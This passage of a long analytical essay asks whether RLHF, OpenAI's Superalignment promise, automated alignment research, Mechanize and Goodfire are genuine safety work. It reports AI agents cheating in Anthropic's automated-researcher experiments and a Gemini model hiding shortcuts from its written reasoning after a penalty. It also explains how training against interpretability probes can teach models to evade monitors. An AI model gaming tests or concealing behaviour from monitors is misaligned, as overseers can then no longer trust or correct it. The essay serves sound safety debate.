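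OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022. Fortune (2022) covered it as a story about alignment and quoted Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, calling alignment "critical to the mission of OpenAI". People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The new models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, and produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked them to be respectful. However, they were no less biased on standard tests, and they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it.

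OpenAI could fairly call InstructGPT alignment work in the narrow sense that the models did what people asked. It was also a major commercial improvement, since customers could get better answers from a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

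Other developers soon adopted RLHF. A keyword search for RLHF and closely related methods finds 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Many people who now work on RLHF have no particular interest in safety. The figures show that mainstream AI research absorbed the method, but they are not evidence that its inventors misled anybody about why they developed it.

#### Christiano's defence

Christiano still defends the work. He argues that it is hard to persuade anyone to study how RLHF might fail until somebody has built it, and that researchers can learn more from a working system than from arguments about a hypothetical one. More ambitious proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as debate, also use many of the same components. And researchers who avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful would get little experience of making anything work.

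On the downsides of RLHF, Christiano argued that it was not very important to companies' profits at the time, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. In his view, if safety researchers had held it back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top ten, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

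Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about profits, since RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He recalled warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Habryka remembered Christiano thinking this unlikely, because capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable.

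Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to its free, convenient chat interface and to the public not knowing how good language models had already become. He thought supervised training on well-written conversations would have had much the same effect.

Some evidence on this soon appeared in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Microsoft had launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was notoriously hostile to some users. Habryka pointed to an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. This would be good evidence if the guess was right. It would also help Christiano's case a little, because it would mean that customers wanted the chatbot because RLHF made it behave better, so the safety and commercial benefits were largely the same.

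The two disagreed less about the numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money would speed up AI development perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies. All of these figures are estimates, and nobody can check what would have happened without ChatGPT.

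Another commenter thought Christiano's argument defeated itself. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, the researchers were responsible for the damage. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently can matter a lot even if it was going to happen. This is right, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit, so a supporter of RLHF can't count the extra years of safety research as a gain and dismiss the extra years of commercial progress as inevitable.

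#### Does the charge stick?

The original researchers said that RLHF was a first step towards alignment, and explained in advance how it would fall short. The work made models behave better and helped companies sell them. Habryka's warnings gave its supporters some reason to expect this, at least by about 2021, but they disagreed with him openly and for reasons that were not absurd. This looks like honest work with both safety and commercial uses. The evidence doesn't settle whether it was good for the world.

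OpenAI was also fairly frank about the limits of RLHF. In July 2023 it wrote that techniques such as RLHF depend on humans' ability to supervise AI and "will not scale to superintelligence". A company trying to pass off RLHF as a solution to the alignment problem would be unlikely to have published that.

Calling RLHF alignment research was honest in 2017, but the same claim can be misleading now. Christiano himself rejects the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses. The preference benchmarks companies use to evaluate such training also largely track general capability. A startup that fine-tunes a sales assistant today and calls it alignment research has far less excuse than OpenAI's researchers did.

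### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made its statement about superintelligence in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans, and OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort". Almost anyone would count the team's research as safety work. The accusation here is about OpenAI's promise, and it matches Vaintrob's example of a safety team with plenty of publicity and little power.

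OpenAI's promise of computing power was vague. The 20% applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100,000 chips, the promise covered 20,000, which would be only 5% of the total if the company later owned 400,000. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it would use the 20% over four years for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that it expected many teams to contribute. Readers could therefore take the computing power as promised either to the new team or to the problem in general. Leike gave both readings that same month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP: "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

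The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team had never received anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

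One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five of them supported Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute", and said it got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

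According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* more recently reported that the team got only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike, who had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and called for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In the remarks Kahn quotes, they did not address the missing chips.

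In a fuller reply to a group of US senators that summer, the company wrote that it had promised at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said that it had always meant this to cover safety work across the company and that it was keeping the promise.

The first part of this defence has some support in the original text, which did mention many teams. But the letter also replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", a much larger category. The 2023 announcement distinguished the two, describing the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. If the company now counts the computing power for those efforts towards the 20%, it is keeping an easier promise than the one it made.

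It is still impossible to say that OpenAI broke the literal promise. The four years end in July 2027, and Kahn's sources could see what their own team received but perhaps not what every other team spent on related problems. Even if the share was only 1 or 2% in the first year, OpenAI could keep the promise by providing most of the computing power in the last year, which is a good reason not to accept a promise that allows such a delay.

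The executives who refused the requests knew that the team was getting far less than OpenAI had led the public to expect, and the company was using the announcement to recruit. Leike told AXRP that he particularly wanted machine learning researchers who hadn't worked much on alignment before, and a fifth of OpenAI's computing power was presumably an attraction. By early 2024 the company had reason to correct the impression it had given. The leadership may still have made the promise in good faith in July 2023 and then found that product teams wanted the same chips.

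### Is automating AI research alignment work?

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The company's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) had already set the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems.

OpenAI later adopted the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the company aimed for a research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher could contribute to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human help. Many safety experts fear RSI because AI capabilities might improve much faster than anyone's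 ability to control the systems.

OpenAI's alignment staff describe their work in similar terms. *Hello World*, the first post on their research blog, defines the work as finding out how to "safely develop and deploy increasingly capable AI", in particular AI capable of RSI. Habryka had hoped that a safety team would first ask whether anyone could build RSI safely, and argue against building it if not. The sentence did not contain the word "safely" when he quoted it. OpenAI seems to have added the word later, along with a footnote acknowledging that the risks could be catastrophic and that research might inform a decision to slow the whole field down.

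An OpenAI safety researcher replied to Habryka that it is easier to study whether a particular path to recursive self-improvement is going well than whether any safe path exists. If attempts to fix problems along the way kept failing, the researcher argued, the people studying that path could publish the evidence and make the best possible case for stopping. The researcher accepted that this is riskier than finding out in advance. This approach also relies on a company stopping work it has invested heavily in because its own employees recommend it.

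#### OpenAI's reasons

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company's website files under both research and safety, states, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." OpenAI argues that automated research could help it solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

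The figures are about research in general. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day to run the agents. A human still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also writes that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and uses RLHF as an example. But he gives a competitive reason too, writing that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

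The editor Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found the argument circular, summarising it as a proposal to answer the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. This is a little harsh, since armies and computer security firms also build tools similar to those they defend against. The weakness is that the defence has to arrive first and work, and OpenAI admits that it can't assume either. It says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and that alignment may not keep pace. Pachocki goes further and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

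OpenAI has published the main objections to its own plan, which makes it hard to show that the company is being deceptive. It even disclosed that when it restricted work on its newest model in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week. The claim that an automated researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher is modest and probably true. Whether it justifies calling the whole project safety work is still disputed, and depends on how much the automation helps alignment compared with everything else.

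#### Does alignment benefit as much?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues for trying to automate this research. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work, and if AI starts to accelerate its own development, there may be too little time for human researchers to do that work alone. Carlsmith sees many ways the plan could fail but thinks it unwise to rely on any of the alternatives.

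A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. A company can judge capabilities by fairly objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failed experiment. It can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong, and some alignment failures would be permanent. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, also disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable.

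Much of the daily work is the same in safety and capabilities research. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* observes that alignment research is plausibly in large part ordinary software and machine learning engineering, such as writing and debugging complicated code. An agent that does this well for an alignment team will also do it well for a capabilities team, which is probably larger.

Alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public test for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own. So when a company announces an automated alignment researcher, outsiders have no standard way to check whether the model is fit for the job.

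Anthropic has at least tested particular cases. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, start from the complaint that the field has far more promising ideas than people to work on them. They gave AI agents the problem that the Superalignment team had studied in December 2023, which is how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. The weak teacher stands in for humans and the strong student for a future AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

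PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result).

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, and the student could get 80% with perfect supervision but gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding. However, it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system.

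Some of the agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified these entries and wrote that the results were "certainly not a sign" that its models had become general-purpose alignment scientists. The company had deliberately chosen a problem with a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack.

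Anthropic reasons that better supervision methods might later help train agents for those vaguer problems. This is plausible, and the company acknowledges the gap between the experiment and that goal. But the scores measured a model's performance on chat, mathematics and coding tasks, which any developer would like a cheap way to improve. The experiment is about safety because of what the weak teacher represents, so a reader unconvinced by the analogy will see a capabilities result.

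Anthropic's later study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, is easier to defend as safety research. In it, Claude tried to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each one it searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on smaller models, and it closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen while developing them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers, though the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their proposals.

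Here Anthropic claimed to have reduced particular failures, and it measured a reduction. It also rejected any method that damaged the models' general capabilities, so that Claude couldn't make a model safe by making it useless. Hendrycks and Mazeika would also want a check for capability gains, which this rule doesn't provide. Anthropic says that it tested only a limited set of capabilities, that its tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that it doesn't know whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

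OpenAI has not published comparable evidence for its claim about automated researchers. In its September post, it sorted the agents' work by stage, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, but engineers write much the same code to train a stronger model as to test a safer one. If OpenAI sorted the same records by purpose, outsiders could see how many of the 3.1 agent workdays went to alignment.

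## What happened when people from the field started companies?

Mechanize is a startup that wants to automate all work. When its founders announced it in April 2025, they didn't claim that it would make AI safer, so they are hard to accuse of safetywashing. Many people in AI safety were still angry, because the three founders came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that safety-minded donors had funded.

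Goodfire sells interpretability tools and claims to make AI safer. According to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its critics fear that the method it is most excited about could ruin one of the few ways to check whether an AI system is safe.

### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022 as a non-profit that studies what drives progress in AI and forecasts its economic effects. He started Mechanize with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett.

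The company planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn office jobs by trial and error. For example, an agent might have to close a firm's monthly accounts while colleagues send it corrections, and it would earn a reward if the books balanced. The founders thought models were still too unreliable, and too bad at carrying out long plans, to do most of what people get paid for. They wanted to sell the environments, tests and training data that would fix this, which is capabilities work by any definition.

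*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Mechanize called its potential market "absurdly large". Workers earn around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu said the company would begin with white-collar jobs, and that wages could rise in the roles AI cannot perform. This reassurance is odd because the company hopes to leave no such roles. He added that people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare.

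Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to his announcement with "You are a traitor." Another X user saw the launch as nearly confirming that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capabilities work. Epoch's account wished the founders luck, which some people read as approval.

Critics who called the founders "traitors" combined three complaints: that the product would do harm, that the founders had broken a promise to donors, and that they had been disloyal to a community. Any one of these could be true without the others.

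#### Harm from the product

An agent that can do every office job can presumably do AI research too. If so, Mechanize's success would also speed up the race to build AI systems that improve themselves, and safety researchers would have less time to prepare.

The founders reject the premise because they think that AI will make people much richer and healthier, that the usual arguments about losing control of it are weak, and that delay is therefore harmful. One of their investors, who disclosed the stake, also argued that economically useful AI is less worrying than the frontier labs' plans for "geniuses in a data center". But it is hard to see how a company could train AI to do general office work without the same skills reaching the systems those labs plan to build.

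Mechanize may also make very little difference. Startups with enormous ambitions are common and mostly fail, and much larger companies, including Tesla and Alphabet, are trying to automate work too. One sceptic of the outcry asked why anyone expected Mechanize to speed up AI more than negligibly.

Anyone who worries about fast progress in AI has reason to dislike Mechanize, though perhaps not to worry about it much. The founders' history doesn't affect this, because the same product would do the same harm if people from outside the field had launched it.

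#### A promise to donors

One critic made a more personal accusation about money, writing that Barnett had accepted funding to study AI trends for the sake of safety and was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up.

Barnett denied that he had ever taken money earmarked for slowing AI down and spent it on accelerating AI. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate investors, and that its founders did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs "in any substantial capacity". As far as he knew, the grant that had paid his salary did not mention slowing AI down. He thought it absurd that an employee should have to follow a past donor's views indefinitely.

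Chris Leong, another critic, found the denial useful but noticed that the word "meaningfully" left room for exceptions. Barnett answered that he had denied the charge clearly, that nobody had offered any evidence for it, and that his critics were treating it as credible anyway. He was right about the evidence, since nobody in their exchange showed that Mechanize had used anything belonging to Epoch. Oliver Habryka had only wondered aloud whether Mechanize would have to pay for Epoch's benchmarks.

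The founders took their knowledge with them. Barnett's critic suspected that years of studying AI trends had helped Barnett see that a company like Mechanize could make money. This is probably true, but the same goes for almost anyone who leaves a research job to start a business. Epoch also published much of its work, so competitors could read it too.

A subtler version of the complaint concerns Epoch rather than Mechanize. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. Suppose its leaders described their views honestly to donors, then changed their minds before they had spent all the money. A commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate halfway through a grant. Most people would think it wrong for the group to spend the rest of the grant on its new cause, and might expect it to offer a refund.

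The comparison is weaker for a research organisation. Epoch's donors paid for forecasts and data, and they got them. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, pointed out that two of the best-known warnings about fast AI progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with both. 80,000 Hours had decided to concentrate on AI after raising money for a wider set of causes, so somebody else asked whether it should also refund its donors, and nobody seemed to have a rule that covered both cases.

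Donors could have protected themselves with written terms. A grantmaker who doesn't want a forecasting group's staff to found a capabilities company can ask for a waiting period, or require the group to publish its datasets so that departing staff gain no private advantage. Without any such term, and without evidence that Mechanize took anything, the charge that Barnett broke a promise to donors fails. The charge is harder to dismiss for Besiroglu, because a co-founder helps decide what donors hear about an organisation. That is a reason to examine what Epoch told donors, but it doesn't show that Epoch misled them.

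#### Disloyalty to a community

Whether the founders betrayed the AI safety community depends partly on whether they ever belonged to it.

Epoch's critics had some grounds for thinking that it shared their aims. Coefficient had funded it. Epoch had appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. An organisation that asks a community for money and staff without mentioning any disagreement can expect people to make that assumption.

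The founders had been open about their opinions. One forum user, who had listened to three long podcasts with Epoch staff, reported that the staff placed themselves between academics, who had good models but didn't take AI seriously, and the safety community, which took AI seriously but lacked good models. In a recorded debate, Barnett and Erdil came close to laughing at the standard arguments for AI risk. The forum user concluded that people who had mistaken them for members of the safety community had only themselves to blame.

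Sevilla said he had helped to start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he now favoured faster development. He worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence, but not much about a violent takeover by AI. He said he had tried to be open about his views, but had changed his mind often and couldn't announce every change. His colleagues held varied views, which he thought improved their forecasts. He stayed at Epoch when the others left.

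His reasons upset people as much as his conclusions did. He wrote that explosive growth in ten years rather than twenty might make a large difference to the health of his older relatives. He also said he would refuse to wait 100 years even if the delay cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. Some effective altruists, who try to count everybody's interests equally, considered this selfish. Others replied that plenty of people work on AI safety to protect their own children without being called selfish.

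That reply exposes a weakness in the charge of disloyalty. If three Epoch researchers had resigned to campaign for a ban on advanced AI, they would also have been using their training and reputations for a cause some of their colleagues didn't share. People at PauseAI would probably not have called them traitors. Much of the anger was about the harm critics expected from Mechanize rather than disloyalty.

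Leong had a better argument, about "burning the commons". A forecasting organisation needs staff who disagree with one another, since a team of worried people may produce pessimistic forecasts. Outsiders also need to be able to talk freely to the staff. Both become harder if the less worried employees leave to profit from the AI boom, because donors will start to screen for belief and researchers will share less.

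Another commenter imagined a lawyer who trains for several years at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a logging company for a much higher salary. Most people would think less of the lawyer, even if no contract forbade the move. Governments often make officials wait before taking certain private jobs for similar reasons, including that an immediate move looks bad. The commenter thought Barnett probably hadn't broken any such norm, but left it to people who know the subject better to say whether the move looked improper. It seems about right to clear Barnett of breaking a norm. The safety community may criticise people for leaving in this way, but it had never told them how long to wait, or that they had joined a side.

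### Goodfire

Goodfire has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its researchers helped found mechanistic interpretability. Outside investors have funded its growth, so the arguments about Epoch's donors mostly don't apply to it. Its founders have stayed close to their old subject, and the dispute is about what happens when a company sells interpretability.

#### Choosing what a model learns

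Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out the company's plan in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants instead to look inside the model during training, see what it is about to learn from each example, and keep only the useful part. He calls this intentional design.

His example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into directions, or features, which people can often label. It then compares each feature with the gradient, which shows how changes in that activity would affect the training error. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of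 words), the score of feature k is

scoreₖ = (1/T) Σₜ aₖ(t) (fₖ · gₜ),

where fₖ is the feature's direction, aₖ(t) is how active it is at token t, and gₜ is the gradient there. Features with large scores are the ones that training on this text would affect most. Some will be about arithmetic, some about pirates, and some about incidental habits such as starting sentences with "So".

Blocking the pirate features fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire looks for methods that give the model an easier alternative. It calls this approach "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradients.

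If this control works on pirates, it might also work on deception. For example, a developer could let a model learn to write good code from an example without also learning to cheat on the tests. It would help with ordinary products too, since customers also want models that learn quickly from a sentence of feedback. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform for training and debugging models in this way.

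#### The objection

Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as a final check. After training, an auditor would look inside the model for signs of lying or scheming that its behaviour doesn't reveal. This only works if the model hasn't learned to defeat the auditor's tools.

Suppose a developer builds a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity and signals when the model is lying. The developer then penalises the model whenever the probe goes off. The model can respond by lying less, or by representing its lies in a way that the probe misses. The probe goes off less often in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the probe alone whether the model has become more honest.

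Some people call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". The question post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* described the general worry that pressure to do well on an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique.

One critic explained that developers already train on a model's behaviour, but can still check its written reasoning and then its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity too, they may have nothing left to check.

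#### Goodfire's answer

McGrath accepts that the simple version of the method has this flaw, but Goodfire's experiments on hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) used a modified version. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, which read the text that the model in training had produced. The model in training could therefore improve its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its internal activity. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

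This is encouraging, but hallucination is probably an easier case than scheming, because a model that makes up a date has no particular reason to hide it from the developer.

Goodfire proposes to address the wider problem by training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to run constantly, so they need to take little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A test before release happens only once, so the developer can use slower tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

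How well this works depends on how different the tools are. The most successful interpretability tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent information. If training makes that assumption false, several of them might fail at once. McGrath acknowledges this risk, calls all the potential solutions hypothetical, and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

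#### Nanda's defence of the research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who had commented on a draft of McGrath's essay, thought the taboo had gone too far. He had himself worked on using interpretability in training, as had researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at the safety non-profit FAR. He considered it a normal area of safety research and thought it would be a mistake not to find out whether it helped.

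Nanda had several reasons. Some goals are easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as that it shouldn't do the right thing only because it knows somebody is watching. Developers also train models on their behaviour all the time, and nobody objects, even though behaviour is an important source of evidence. Interpretability wasn't yet much of a check, so there was little to lose by weakening it. He didn't trust any existing lie detector, and considered the tests that Anthropic had begun to report experimental.

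He also thought some versions were much riskier than others. A developer who trains against one fixed probe can probably build another afterwards, but a developer who rebuilds the probe every 100 steps and keeps training against it may end up with a model that no probe can read. Rebuilding the probe would probably also make the training more effective, so a company that sells such tools would have a commercial reason to offer the most damaging version.

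Nanda took some comfort from how hard it would be to add any of this to a frontier lab's training system, but another participant thought it would take a few days of work. Nanda partly conceded the point and noted that the reward models in RLHF already resemble probes. Labs have trained against reward models for years without obvious harm to interpretability. The resemblance is limited, because a reward model is normally a separate network that judges finished answers.

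#### Studying a method and selling it

One of Nanda's critics said he was answering the wrong complaint. They objected to Goodfire helping frontier labs use the method in exchange for money, not to research on the method.

The distinction matters because a researcher who doesn't know whether a method hides bad behaviour has a reason to run an experiment, while a lab that sees an immediate benefit has a reason to use the method until somebody proves that it does harm. Another critic thought the labs already worked this way, and called it an inverted burden of proof. Nanda replied that the experiment would be easy and that he would probably get a MATS scholar to do it, even if Goodfire never did. But he would want evidence that the tool had been useful in the first place, as well as evidence that a model had learned to hide something from it.

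McGrath took part in a similar argument, and some of what he said reassured his critics. He said he would endorse using these techniques in a frontier training run only if the problem of separate training and testing had a strong solution, and that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. He also thought frontier labs would make terrible customers, because there are so few that each would demand exclusive rights, and any of them could copy the technique and stop paying.

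When a critic asked for a promise that Goodfire would never sell to the leading labs, McGrath declined. He said Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or techniques that improved alignment and only slightly improved capabilities. He also argued that a really good training method would be worthless unless somebody used it on the models that mattered. This is a fair point, because a safety technique that never reaches a frontier lab can't make frontier models safer, and a permanent ban would therefore defeat the purpose of the research.

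The critic still thought Goodfire was the wrong organisation to run the experiments. It had a valuation to justify, and it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath said the agreements were no longer part of the default paperwork and accepted that they had somewhat reduced trust in Goodfire. Such agreements matter more at Goodfire than at most startups, because an employee would probably be the first to notice if a safety tool had stopped working.

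The critic also predicted that a frontier lab would eventually buy the company. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which already had Anthropic's backing. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had talked to Goodfire several times that summer while their staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

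Goodfire reportedly turned down $5 billion from OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) invites readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives. The refusal is some evidence that the founders care about more than a quick sale, though founders who expected their company to be worth $20 billion would also refuse.

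#### Work inside OpenAI

The two companies soon found another way to work together. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would examine OpenAI's models from the inside.

OpenAI described the main objective of Goodfire's work as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its main audience as OpenAI's own researchers, who would use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This arrangement differs from what most people mean by an outside evaluation. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

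Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unflattering, and Apollo may explain publicly how any restrictions limited its work.

Apollo's access is still narrow. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

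Monitoring and debugging fit what McGrath had said Goodfire might sell to a frontier lab, and nothing in OpenAI's description shows that Goodfire is helping it train against a probe. But monitoring and debugging can naturally lead to such training. If Goodfire finds a feature linked to cheating, OpenAI's researchers will want to remove the cheating, and the feature will be the most convenient thing to train on. A public account of how OpenAI used each finding would show whether it had trained on any of them.

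#### Evidence from late 2026

Google has since reported an example of the failure that Goodfire's critics fear, although it did not involve a model's internals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anybody who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

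A model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning just by writing different words. Changing how it represents the shortcut internally, while still taking it, may be easy or much harder. If it is much harder, Google's accident would be weak evidence about Goodfire's method. The accident is most relevant to the version that uses a frozen copy, because that version also rewards a model for what it writes. Goodfire found that its probe still worked after training, which suggests the accident is less relevant to its method, at least for hallucinations.

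Anthropic's interpretability team supported the critics in a different way in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

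Nanda's argument that there was little to lose is now weaker, because a training method that made models harder to interpret could damage a monitor that a frontier lab uses. But tools that put internal activity into words are much like some of those Goodfire wanted to reserve for testing. If these tools keep improving, Goodfire's plan to train with one set of tools and test with another becomes more realistic.

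A project that Ai2 described in September 2026 also gives some evidence of what Goodfire can do without a frontier lab. Ai2 is a non-profit that releases AI models along with their training data. In the project, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. Because the model and data are open, outsiders can look for side effects that Goodfire missed.

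### Judging the two companies

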